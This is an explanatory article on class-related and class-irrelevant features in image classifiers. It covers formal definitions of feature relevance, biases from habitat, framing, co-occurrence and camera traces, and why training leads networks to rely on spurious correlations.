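# Class-related and class-irrelevant features in images, and why classifiers depend on both

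## What makes a feature class-related or class-irrelevant

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "elephant", "butterfly" or "plate". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn how to assign labels from a large collection of labelled photographs. A photograph labelled "elephant" may also show grass and weather and contain traces left by the camera, and the network can learn to use any of these. Researchers therefore separate class-related features, which belong to the thing the label names, from class-irrelevant features, which do not. This distinction is easy to make in a single photograph but much harder to define, partly because researchers use "irrelevant" in two senses.

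### Training and testing

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024, *Explainable AI needs formalization*) describe supervised learning as adjusting the numbers θ in a function f so that f(x) comes close to a target y on a set of example pairs (x, y). For an image classifier, x is the grid of pixel values, y is the correct label and θ is the network's weights.

At each step of the search, the training program feeds the network a batch of images, and the network returns a score for every class. A loss function turns these scores and the correct labels into one number, the loss, which is high when the correct classes have low scores. The program then works out which way to shift each weight to lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. The loss function uses only the scores and the labels, and neither marks which pixels belong to the elephant.

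A network might fit its training images by memorising them, so developers hold back other images for testing. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, 50,000 validation images for choosing between versions of a model, and 100,000 test images. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that this procedure assumes test images come from the same distribution as training images. They add that infinitely many functions fit any training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which of them the training finds. One function might identify elephants by their trunks and another by the savannah around them, and the two could score about equally well if elephants stand on savannah in the test images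 too.

The definition of "feature" needs to be broad enough to cover both trunks and savannah. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from the input to a real number, such as one that measures how furry an image is. The greenness of the lower half of a picture is a feature in this sense, and so is a faint pixel pattern that no person would notice. Haufe and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean a single number in the input, which for a photograph would be one value of one pixel.

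"Clean data" means images and labels that nobody has tampered with. In poisoned data, an attacker has altered some of the data, for instance by pasting a small pattern onto some training images and changing their labels. Clean data can still be lopsided. For example, every elephant in a clean collection may be standing on grass because that is where the photographers found them.

### The elephant photograph

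Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, illustrate the distinction with a photograph of an elephant in three versions. The first is the original. On the second they marked by hand the blocks of the image that they consider class-related, and everything outside those blocks is class-irrelevant. The third is an attention map, a coloured overlay that shows which regions weigh most in a trained model's answer. Ears, tusks and trunk are their examples of class-related features, and background elements their example of the other kind. They reason that pictures labelled "elephant" share the ears, tusks and trunk wherever these sit in the frame, while the rest may differ from picture to picture. (Their paper is about an attack that uses such shared features to force a model's prediction.)

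*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) turns the judgment made by hand for one picture into a procedure for many classes. It defines a core feature as one that is always part of the object's definition, and a spurious feature as one that is likely to occur with the object but isn't part of it. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi took five visual patterns that a trained network used heavily and showed them to paid online workers, along with the class's definition and sample images. Five workers labeled each pattern as main object, separate object or background. If most of them chose separate object or background, Singla and Feizi counted the pattern as spurious. They found 160 spurious patterns among the 1,160, spread over 93 classes, including flowers for "butterfly", food for "plate" and fingers for "band aid".

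The procedure makes the judgment repeatable, but the judgment still depends on people. "Always part of the object" is also stricter than it sounds, since an elephant seen from behind shows no tusks. Whether a feature is class-related also depends on the label. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet picture from the class "tench", a freshwater fish, in which an angler holds up the catch. ImageNet has a class for "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so the only label available is the fish, and the person is class-irrelevant. With a different list of labels, the person would be class-related. "Class-irrelevant" therefore describes a relation between a feature and a label, so a picture without a label has no class-irrelevant part.

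### Two meanings of "irrelevant"

So far "irrelevant" has meant "not part of the object". A statistician would more naturally take it to mean "independent of the label", so that knowing the feature doesn't help in guessing the class. A feature can be irrelevant in the first sense and still predict the label, but authors sometimes conflate the two senses. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, then defines a spurious correlation as an association between that attribute and the label. Read as statistics, these definitions contradict each other, because an attribute associated with the label does predict it, at least a little. Presumably "non-predictive" is meant in the first sense, that the attribute isn't part of the object and so shouldn't be used to predict the class.

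Mutual information puts a number on the second sense. Written I(F;Y), it measures how much knowing a feature F reduces the uncertainty about the label Y. Uncertainty here is entropy, counted in bits. If there are two classes and one of them has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when the class is certain. Then I(F;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|F), where the last term is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows F. The result is zero exactly when F and Y are independent.

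Take the stock example of cows, which people tend to photograph in pastures, and camels, which they tend to photograph in deserts. Suppose a collection has 500 pictures of each. Of the cows, 450 stand on grass and 50 on sand; of the camels, 450 stand on sand and 50 on grass. Before looking at the ground, the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit. Someone who sees sand knows that the animal is a camel with probability 0.9, and someone who sees grass is equally sure of a cow. Either way the remaining entropy is H(0.1), about 0.47 bits, so

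I(F;Y) = 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The ground is not part of a cow or a camel, but it supplies more than half of the information needed to tell them apart, and a rule that uses only the ground is right 90% of the time. This information drops quickly as the match between ground and animal weakens. If the ground fits the animal in 60% of pictures, it carries only 0.03 bits, and at 50% it carries none. The ground would then be label-independent as well as class-irrelevant, although each photograph of a cow on grass would look the same as before.

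A feature can also belong to an object without helping to classify it. In a collection of cows and camels, having four legs doesn't help tell the two apart because both animals have them.

A possibly cleaner test than "part of the object" is to change the feature, leave everything else alone, and see whether the correct label changes. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares this test with the statistical test of whether a feature predicts the label, using short restaurant reviews instead of images, and shows that neither property implies the other. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but swapping it for "sushi" doesn't change a sentence's sentiment. Grass in pictures of cows is the same kind of feature. Conversely, suppose four reviews are equally common: the food was delicious, wasn't delicious, was disappointing, or wasn't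 disappointing. Each of the words "was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" appears in one positive and one negative review, so no single word predicts the sentiment, yet changing any of them flips it. Eisenstein concludes that no purely statistical criterion can identify the troublesome correlations, and that doing so requires knowledge of the task. For images, even the test of changing the feature is imperfect, because an elephant without tusks is still an elephant, yet few people would call tusks class-irrelevant.

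### A feature that is useless alone and needed in company

Mutual information, as used above, measures one feature at a time, which can be misleading. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-feature example that translates easily to photographs.

Suppose the task is to tell a pale animal from a dark one by its brightness. Let the class signal be +1 for pale and −1 for dark. The lighting also varies. It is +1 for sun and −1 for shade, and each occurs equally often for both classes. The first feature, x1, is the brightness of the animal in the picture, which is the class signal plus the lighting. The second, x2, is the brightness of a patch of ground beside the animal, which depends only on the lighting.

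A pale animal in the sun gives x1 = 2 and a dark one in the shade gives x1 = −2, so x1 alone identifies both. But a pale animal in the shade and a dark one in the sun both give x1 = 0. A classifier that uses only x1 has to guess in these cases, which make up half the total, so its accuracy is 75%. A classifier that uses only x2 gets 50%, which is chance, because the light is unrelated to the species. With both features, a classifier can compute x1 − x2, which removes the effect of the light and leaves only the class signal, so its accuracy is 100%. For example, when x1 is 0, the animal must be dark if the ground is bright and pale if the ground is dim.

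Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable, because it helps suppress a disturbance in another feature. In the toy case the disturbance cancels perfectly, but Wilming and colleagues also work out a version in which the disturbances in the two features are random and only partly correlated. The best linear classifier then gives x2 a weight of −c·s1/s2 relative to the weight on x1, where c is the correlation between the disturbances and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations. Unless c or s1 is zero, this classifier uses a feature that is independent of the label. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the labelled one could play this role in real image classification, but they don't measure any of these effects. Still, the arithmetic shows that a model may use the background to correct for disturbances in the animal's features, so its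 use of the background does not prove that it treats the background as a clue to the class.

*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases by splitting the information that two features jointly carry about the label into four amounts: what only the first supplies, what only the second supplies, what either could supply (redundant information), and what appears only when the two are combined (synergistic information). In the lighting example, the total is 1 bit. The animal's brightness alone supplies half a bit, the ground alone supplies nothing, and the other half bit is synergistic.

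Halder and colleagues applied the scheme to Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The background carried 0.167 bits of unique information, and the bird less than a millionth of a bit. After they balanced the dataset so that each kind of bird appeared equally often over each background, the background's unique information dropped to about 0.0001 bits and the bird's rose to 0.009. The values changed in the expected direction, but their absolute sizes deserve less trust, since a bird's shape plainly helps to identify it. The method first sorts image regions into clusters, and any detail lost in the sorting counts as no information. Halder and colleagues also warn that small changes in the data can shift the values a great deal. The scheme measures how predictive each part of the image is, but a person must first specify which pixels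 are core and which are spurious.

### Strong and weak relevance

Machine-learning researchers met the same difficulty long before modern image classifiers, when deciding which columns of a data table they could drop. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) found that four existing definitions of relevance each gave odd results on a simple example, and they proposed two degrees of relevance instead. Here, Xi is the feature in question and Si is the set of all the other features.

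Xi is strongly relevant if, for at least one combination of values that can actually occur,

p(Y = y | Xi = xi, Si = si) ≠ p(Y = y | Si = si).

This inequality means that Xi gives information about the label that all the other features together do not. Xi is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but the same inequality holds for some smaller set of the other features, so it adds information only when certain other features are missing. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant.

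*Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) restates this in terms of the optimal Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that always picks the most likely class according to the true probabilities. Removing a strongly relevant feature makes this classifier worse, but removing a weakly relevant one does no harm as long as its substitutes remain.

Their test case has five yes-or-no features. The label is "yes" when exactly one of X1 and X2 is "yes". X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 is always the opposite of X3. X1 is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because each can replace the other. X3 and X5 are irrelevant. But none of the five has any mutual information with the label on its own, just as no single word did in the four restaurant reviews.

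If the animal's body is always enough to tell a cow from a camel in a photograph, the ground is weakly relevant, because it is informative only when the body is not known. If some animals are too small, dark or hidden to identify, the ground adds information even when everything else in the picture is known, so it is strongly relevant. The lighting in the earlier example is also strongly relevant, even though it has zero mutual information with the class. So hardly any of what Ge and colleagues left unmarked in the elephant picture is sure to be irrelevant in this stricter sense.

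A relevant feature also may not be useful to a real learning algorithm, which has limited data and takes computational shortcuts. John and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which four features completely determined the label and a fifth agreed with it 75% of the time. A standard program for learning decision trees put the fifth feature at the top of its tree and got 18.8% of test cases wrong. A search that dropped features one at a time reduced the error to zero. Kohavi and John also describe how an irrelevant feature can be useful. A feature that always equals one is irrelevant by every definition, but a simple linear classifier with its threshold fixed at zero may need it, because the weight on that feature acts as an adjustable threshold.

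### How the common terms line up

Few authors use the terms "class-related" and "class-irrelevant". Most use another pair of terms, and often another criterion. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations to see why each paper considered a correlation spurious. The most common reason was failure to generalise to new data (126 papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (104), potential for harm (80) and unlikeness to human reasoning (53). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 12 relied on causation, the textbook criterion in statistics. "Shortcut" also has no settled meaning. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find three senses in use: a feature that works on the usual test data but fails elsewhere, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes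 can disrupt.

Not every author uses "spurious" to mean harmful. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) note in *Spawrious* that people also rely on context. They call a spurious feature harmful only if it can trigger the prediction by itself, without the object in the image.

| Terms | What decides | Where the pair departs from class-related and class-irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Core and spurious (Singla and Feizi) | Whether the feature is always part of the object or only tends to appear with it | Almost the same line, but "spurious" leaves out class-irrelevant features with no link to the class |
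| Core and noise (Li and colleagues) | Whether the feature's values match the labels without exception or show no correlation with them | A background that matched the class in every possible image would count as core |
| Foreground and background (Halder and colleagues) | Which side of the object's outline the pixels lie on | Sunlight on the animal's back lies in the foreground and is class-irrelevant |
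| Relevant and irrelevant (Kohavi and John) | Whether the feature ever adds information about the label | A predictive background is relevant, and so is the lighting in the example above |
| Robust and non-robust (Ilyas and colleagues) | Whether a predictive feature stays predictive under small adversarial changes | Either kind can occur on the object or in the background |
| Robust and non-robust (Ge and colleagues) | Whether the feature is closely tied to the class | The same line, under names that usually mean something else |

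The last two rows cause the most confusion. Ilyas and colleagues label the two classes y = +1 and y = −1 and call a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary can alter every image slightly, in whatever way lowers it most. Otherwise it is non-robust. In the cow and camel example, let cows be the class +1, and let the ground score +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The ground matches the class in 90% of images, so the average of y·f(x) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the ground is a useful feature. It is also robust in any ordinary sense of "slightly", because changes too small to notice can't turn grass into sand. A faint pattern in an elephant's skin that correlates with the label but can be reversed by tiny pixel changes would be non-robust, even though it is on the elephant.

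Ge and colleagues classify these two examples the opposite way, listing background elements among the non-robust features. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that attacks limited to small perturbations mainly extract "non-robust features", which is much closer to how Ilyas and colleagues use the term.

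## How the two kinds of feature come to occur together in photographs

Grass predicts cows in a clean dataset because cows graze, people photograph them while they graze, and dataset builders download the photographs. Each of these steps can make a class-irrelevant feature correlate with a label, and so can the camera and the software that saves the file.

### Where things live

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the service's top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the water, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

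A few pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues measured the effect with camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when they detect heat or motion. No photographer chooses the framing, and the background at each trap hardly changes. The dataset had 57,868 images from 20 traps in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten traps. It got 19.06% wrong on pictures that the same traps took on other days, and 41.04% wrong on pictures from nine other traps. The overall mix of species was similar, but the mix differed from trap to trap. If one trap photographs mostly bobcats and another mostly opossums, the rocks and bushes in view help to predict the animal, but only at those two traps.

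Scenery probably explains only part of the 22-point gap in error rate between familiar and new traps. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar traps and 19.56% at new ones, so about half of the gap remained. The traps also differed in lighting, viewing angle and camera type, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

### How people frame a subject

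People tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture, a habit that *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) calls photographer bias. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that most objects in ImageNet sit near the centre and that the average object fills about half the frame. A central position can't do much to separate the classes if nearly all of them share it, but size can help, because toyshops fill the frame and balance beams take up little of it. The viewing angle can also help. People rarely photograph a television from behind, as *Objaverse* (2022) points out, and *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) found that ImageNet's mugs and soap dispensers mostly stand upright on tables. Networks trained on ImageNet failed when these objects were tilted.

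Framing also determines how much background a model can use. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with generated scenery, and pasted the objects back at different sizes. ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 76.13% of the original pictures correctly. With the object in the centre and covering a quarter of the picture, it scored 65.87% on the object's own background and 46.58% on a randomly chosen one. With the object covering a sixteenth, the scores were 38.62% and 8.71%. Pasted rectangles look artificial, which probably lowers all four scores for pasted objects, but switching to a random background still reduced accuracy by 19 points for the larger objects and 30 points for the smaller ones.

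### Which objects appear together

Some objects share pictures because people use them in the same place, as with toasters and microwaves, or hummingbirds and feeders. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, scored such pairs with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / ( −log p(a, b) )

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both objects. The score is 0 if the objects are independent and 1 if they only ever appear together. Suppose 1% of images show a toaster, 2% show a microwave and 0.5% show both. If the two were independent, both would appear in 0.02% of images. They therefore appear together 25 times as often as expected by chance, and the score is log 25 / log 200, or about 0.61.

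Gairola and colleagues computed these scores for the 80 object categories in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They then compared how well models recognised an object beside its usual neighbours and beside unusual ones. In the main comparison, which covered several kinds of model, recognition scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower with unusual neighbours.

To check whether objects in unusual combinations are just harder to recognize, the researchers also generated artificial scenes and asked people to list the objects in them. People found 98.3% of the target objects when they appeared alone and 97.3% when they appeared beside things that never occur with them in COCO. A classifier trained on COCO dropped from 98.0% to 67.0%. This check used an early version of the scenes, but bad rendering is unlikely to explain why the classifier lost 31 points when people lost only one.

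### How people search for, select and label images

The builders of ImageNet searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each class and paid workers to select the suitable images. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tried to rebuild ImageNet without selection by workers. They searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and kept an image if its caption named the class and was close in meaning to the class's definition. This gave them 822,000 images in 915 classes.

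Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy on the new collection. The new images don't seem to be harder in themselves, since the accuracy of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions, differed by only about 2 points between the two collections. CLIP may have had an advantage, though, on images chosen by caption. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the new images were significantly more varied than the original ImageNet pictures.

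Shirali and Hardt attribute ImageNet's stereotypical images to the fact that workers saw each image when selecting it. A caption such as "our dog on holiday" gives little information about how the picture looks, so selecting by caption preserves much of the variety. A worker who sees the picture can reject a dog that is half hidden or in a strange place, which leaves the stereotypical dogs. ImageNetV2, a later remake of the ImageNet test set, supports this explanation, because the versions whose images had been approved by fewer workers are more like the caption-only collection. However, the similarity measure covers the whole image, so it doesn't separate stereotyped backgrounds from stereotyped dogs.

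The list of labels adds correlations of its own, such as the one between anglers and the label "tench".

### What the camera and the file leave behind

A photograph also contains traces of how it was taken and stored. The lens, sensor and exposure all affect the pixel values, and so does JPEG compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding fine detail. People rarely notice these traces.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of the camera and of file processing in 47 vision encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which other programs use to classify images or search for similar ones. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier to predict a property of the camera or the file from its numbers. For the camera properties, they collected 356,459 Flickr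 photographs with the camera's settings attached, and covered the central 95% of each picture so that the classifier could not infer the camera from the subject. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. With every encoder trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, the classifier identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and with some, more than 30%. Encoders trained without labels or captions generally had the weakest traces of file processing.

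They then tested whether the traces affect predictions. They classified each test image by finding the labelled images most similar to it, and recompressed the labelled images in two ways. In one version, the images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one; the other version reversed this. An encoder that ignored compression would do equally well in both, but many encoders did not. When compression varied at random across all classes, accuracy fell only slightly, so the traces interfere mainly when they correlate with the classes.

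One test of the camera's effect used 730 objects and scenes, each photographed once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same object or scene in a database. Some encoders that did this almost perfectly fell below 85% when the other pictures in the database came from the same type of camera as the photograph they were given.

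In August 2026 much of the same team proposed a cause. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that people photograph and process some subjects in characteristic ways, so that the traces predict the label and training picks them up. The traces are present even in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet:

| Trace | Possible answers | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from the network's features |
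|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 16.7% | 37.3% |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% | 63.4% |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1% | 23.8% |
| Aperture | 17 | 5.9% | 11.9% |

This network was 78.2% accurate on unmodified images. Switching which classes shared the test image's compression changed the accuracy by 2.7 points, and switching which classes shared its resizing changed the accuracy by 4.2 points.

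Stojnić and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely compression follows the class. This measure is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when they correspond completely. Its value was 0.047 in ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k held stronger traces of compression, and these traces disturbed their predictions more. But the two collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence that the closer association caused these differences.

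Their controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. They defined 22 JPEG settings, from 11 quality levels and two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. At a probability of 0%, the compression setting carried no information about the class, while at 100% it narrowed the choice from 1,000 classes to about 45.

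They trained a new ResNet-50 at each strength of correlation. At zero, the network's features predicted the compression little better than chance. As the correlation grew, the features predicted it better, and compression disturbed the network's classifications more. The features also became better at predicting resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although nobody had tied these to the classes, which suggests that the network had learned to use fine pixel detail in general. Weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, but strong ones reduced it a lot. ImageNet's natural correlation is at the weak end, so this cause probably matters less in an ordinary classifier than habitat or company.

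The correlations are larger in web data. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned collection of captioned web images, still have their camera settings attached. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. They drew three subsets of 6.4 million images, with correlations between topic and camera settings of 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396, and trained models on each using CLIP's training method. The models trained on the subset with the strongest correlation were the most sensitive to a change of camera and the least accurate on ordinary images. The correlation was less clearly related to how well the camera settings could be predicted from the models' features.

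### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal the problem

Developers usually split a collection of images at random into training and test sets. Both sets then keep any spurious correlations the collection already has. If 90% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, about 90% of the cows in each set will too, and a rule based only on the ground will score about as well in testing as in training. *SpurBreast* (2025), a study of breast scans, describes random splitting as a way to keep spurious correlations from arising, but a random split only avoids creating new ones.

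Stojnić and colleagues showed this directly by also recompressing the test images, using the same setting for each class as in training. As the correlation got stronger, the networks scored higher on these images and lower on ordinary test images. Someone who had only the recompressed test set would have picked the network that did worst on ordinary images. Similarly, a developer with pictures from only Beery and colleagues' ten training traps would have reported an error of 19% and not known that it was 41% at other traps.

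Medical studies have had the same problem. *What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, found that researchers generally trained and tested their skin-lesion networks on the same dataset. The review describes a network with a reported AUC (the chance that a diseased case scores higher than a healthy one) of 0.91. On a new collection, the network diagnosed 29 of 100 lesions correctly. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the drop could have several causes, but the original test gave no indication of it.

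### Why more of the same data does not help

A larger dataset removes chance pairings of an object with a setting. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* that when a class has few pictures, they often all show the same setting, such as open ocean for speedboats. If half of all speedboat photographs show the ocean, five random ones will all show it about 3% of the time, and fifty almost never will.

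If the way pictures are collected favours ocean backgrounds, adding more pictures only makes the correlation easier to learn. Suppose a background feature matches the class in 52% of images, where chance would give 50%. In 100 images, random variation of about 5 points hides this 2-point difference, but in a million images the variation is only about 0.05 points and the difference is clear. According to *UNMASK* (2026), Gardner and colleagues reported in 2021 that systematic biases in annotation make spurious correlations in text data more pronounced as datasets grow.

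The evidence from images mostly suggests that collecting more of them in the same way does little to separate the two kinds of feature. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped images from each trap, accuracy at new traps was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. They expected images from many more locations to narrow the gap, but that would change how the images are collected. Gairola and colleagues found a gap between usual and unusual neighbours of 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million images, and 11.0 points for OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion. That is only one pair of models, and larger networks did narrow the gap, though none closed it. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) found similar links between gender and surroundings in COCO and in LAION-2B, which has thousands of times as many images.

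Artificial images may not help either. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression as those trained on photographs. The researchers suspect that the generator reproduces the traces in the photographs it was trained on.

### Stable and accidental co-occurrence

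Photographs of fish often show water because fish live there, and this will remain true of new photographs. The link between a ruler and skin cancer depends instead on how doctors take the photographs. If doctors at one clinic measure only the lesions that worry them, a ruler will predict cancer in that clinic's pictures, but not in pictures from a clinic that measures every lesion. Surgeons also often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove, and *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* describes a study in which such markings raised the melanoma scores that networks gave to harmless moles.

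Whether a correlation does harm depends on whether it lasts, as Stojnić and colleagues note, and a dataset doesn't show whether it will. Suppose water appears in 90% of fish pictures and 10% of the others, and a ruler appears in 90% of melanoma pictures and 10% of the others. The two tables of counts are identical, and so are the mutual information and the held-out accuracy of predicting the class from that feature alone. The correlations differ only in whether they would hold in pictures nobody has collected, and predicting that requires knowledge of fish and of clinics. Even the correlation between fish and water, the more stable of the two, has exceptions, such as pictures of a tench in an angler's hands.

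If a correlation disappears in a second collection of photographs, it was not stable, but a correlation that appears in both may still be spurious. *UNMASK* criticises a method that finds spurious patterns in text by comparing datasets, because the method works only if at least one dataset lacks the pattern, and datasets built under the same annotation rules often share it. Similarly, if two hospitals both circle suspicious moles in ink, the ink will predict melanoma in both collections.

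## Why training leads a model to use both

Because the loss depends only on the scores and the labels, training gives weight to any feature that predicts the label, whether it belongs to the elephant or to the savannah around it. Features can also gain weight by chance, or because they help the model use other features. Models often rely on class-irrelevant features more than these reasons would justify, and researchers disagree about why.

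### The first update

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a logistic classifier, which multiplies each feature xj by a weight wj and adds up the products to get a score s. Let the label y be +1 for cows and −1 for camels, so that a positive score means "cow". The loss on one image is

log(1 + exp(−y·s))

which is close to zero when the score is large and has the correct sign. To lower this loss, the training program moves wj by an amount proportional to

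y·xj / (1 + exp(y·s)).

When all the weights are zero, every score is zero and the denominator is 2 for every image. The first update to wj is therefore proportional to the average of y·xj, which is the same average that Ilyas and colleagues use to decide whether a feature is useful. The update doesn't depend on whether the feature belongs to the animal.

In the earlier cow and camel example, the average for the ground was 0.8. If the animal's shape also takes values of +1 and −1 and matches the class in 95% of the images, its average is 0.9, so the ground gains eight-ninths as much weight as the shape. A feature of this kind that matches the class in half of the images has an average of 0 and gains no weight.

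A feature also gains weight faster when its values are larger. If the ground feature is +B or −B and matches the class with probability p, its average is (2p − 1)B, so a strong but less reliable feature can gain weight faster than a weak but reliable one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a simplified neural network with one part for the core feature and another for the spurious one. At the start of training, the spurious part learns faster if and only if the strength of its feature, multiplied by 2p − 1, exceeds the strength of the core feature. At p = 0.9, the spurious feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. When it is, the loss on exceptions, such as cows on sand, rises from the start while the loss on the other images falls.

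The last layer of a deep network works much like a logistic classifier, except that its features are the outputs of earlier layers, which also change during training. The calculation therefore shows only the direction of the first training steps.

### Chance correlations

Because any collection of images is finite, even features that are independent of the label correlate slightly with it in that collection. Suppose there are 1,000 images, half from each class, and 10,000 features that are +1 or −1 at random. Each feature's correlation with the label is typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, in either direction, but the strongest is about 0.13, and about 16 exceed 0.1. A feature with a correlation of 0.13 agrees with the class in about 56% of the images, and the first update gives it roughly a sixth of the weight that the ground receives.

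These features have a much larger effect together. Every training image contributes to the averages that set the weights, so it shifts each weight very slightly towards its own correct answer. If the ground adds 0.8 to the score of an image whose class it matches, the 10,000 random features together add about 10 in the correct direction, give or take 3. They are enough to classify about 99.9% of the training images correctly after a single update. This is memorisation, because on new images the same features add nothing on average and their accuracy is 50%. Real image features overlap, so the effect in photographs is probably weaker.

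Chance correlations can also make a model rely more on spurious features. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, simulated data with one core feature that was enough to classify every example, one spurious feature that matched the class 90% of the time, and 1,024 random features. Logistic classifiers put considerable weight on the random features, and reached good accuracy only by also using the spurious feature. They kept substantial weight on the spurious feature until they had thousands of training examples. With a million images, the strongest of the 10,000 chance correlations above would be only about 0.004.

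### Shape, background and blur

A class-irrelevant feature may also gain weight because it affects how the model should use another feature, as lighting did in the example of pale and dark animals. Blur can have the same effect. Suppose half of the cow pictures and half of the camel pictures are blurred, so blur alone carries no information about the class. The animal's shape indicates the correct class in 95% of clear pictures but only 80% of blurred ones. The background indicates it in 90% of both, and its errors are unrelated to those of the shape.

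A classifier that uses only the shape is right 87.5% of the time, the average of 95% and 80%. One that detects blur can follow the stronger cue in each picture, which is the shape when the picture is clear and the background when it is blurred. It is right 92.5% of the time, and no rule based on these three features can do better. But its accuracy depends on the background continuing to match the class:

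| Background matches the class in | Shape alone | Background alone | Stronger cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pictures | 87.5% | 90% | 92.5% |
| 50% (random backgrounds) | 87.5% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 10% | 52.5% |

Following the stronger cue beats using shape alone as long as the background matches the class in more than 80% of pictures.

### Easy features before reliable ones

The classifier in this example uses the background exactly as much as its reliability warrants. In 2020, several research groups showed that neural networks can rely on such features much more than their reliability warrants.

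Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures that combined one of ten shapes with one of ten textures and one of ten colours. A simple linear classifier could read colour most easily from the internal values of untrained networks, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on tasks in which two of the properties predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented the properties in the same order of clarity, with colour much clearer than shape, and shape clearer than texture. Some networks even represented the less clear of the two predictive properties less clearly than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

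Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable but harder one, this time using strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other 16 contained a hard feature that required combining digits non-linearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while they varied the easy feature's reliability from 50% to 100%. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

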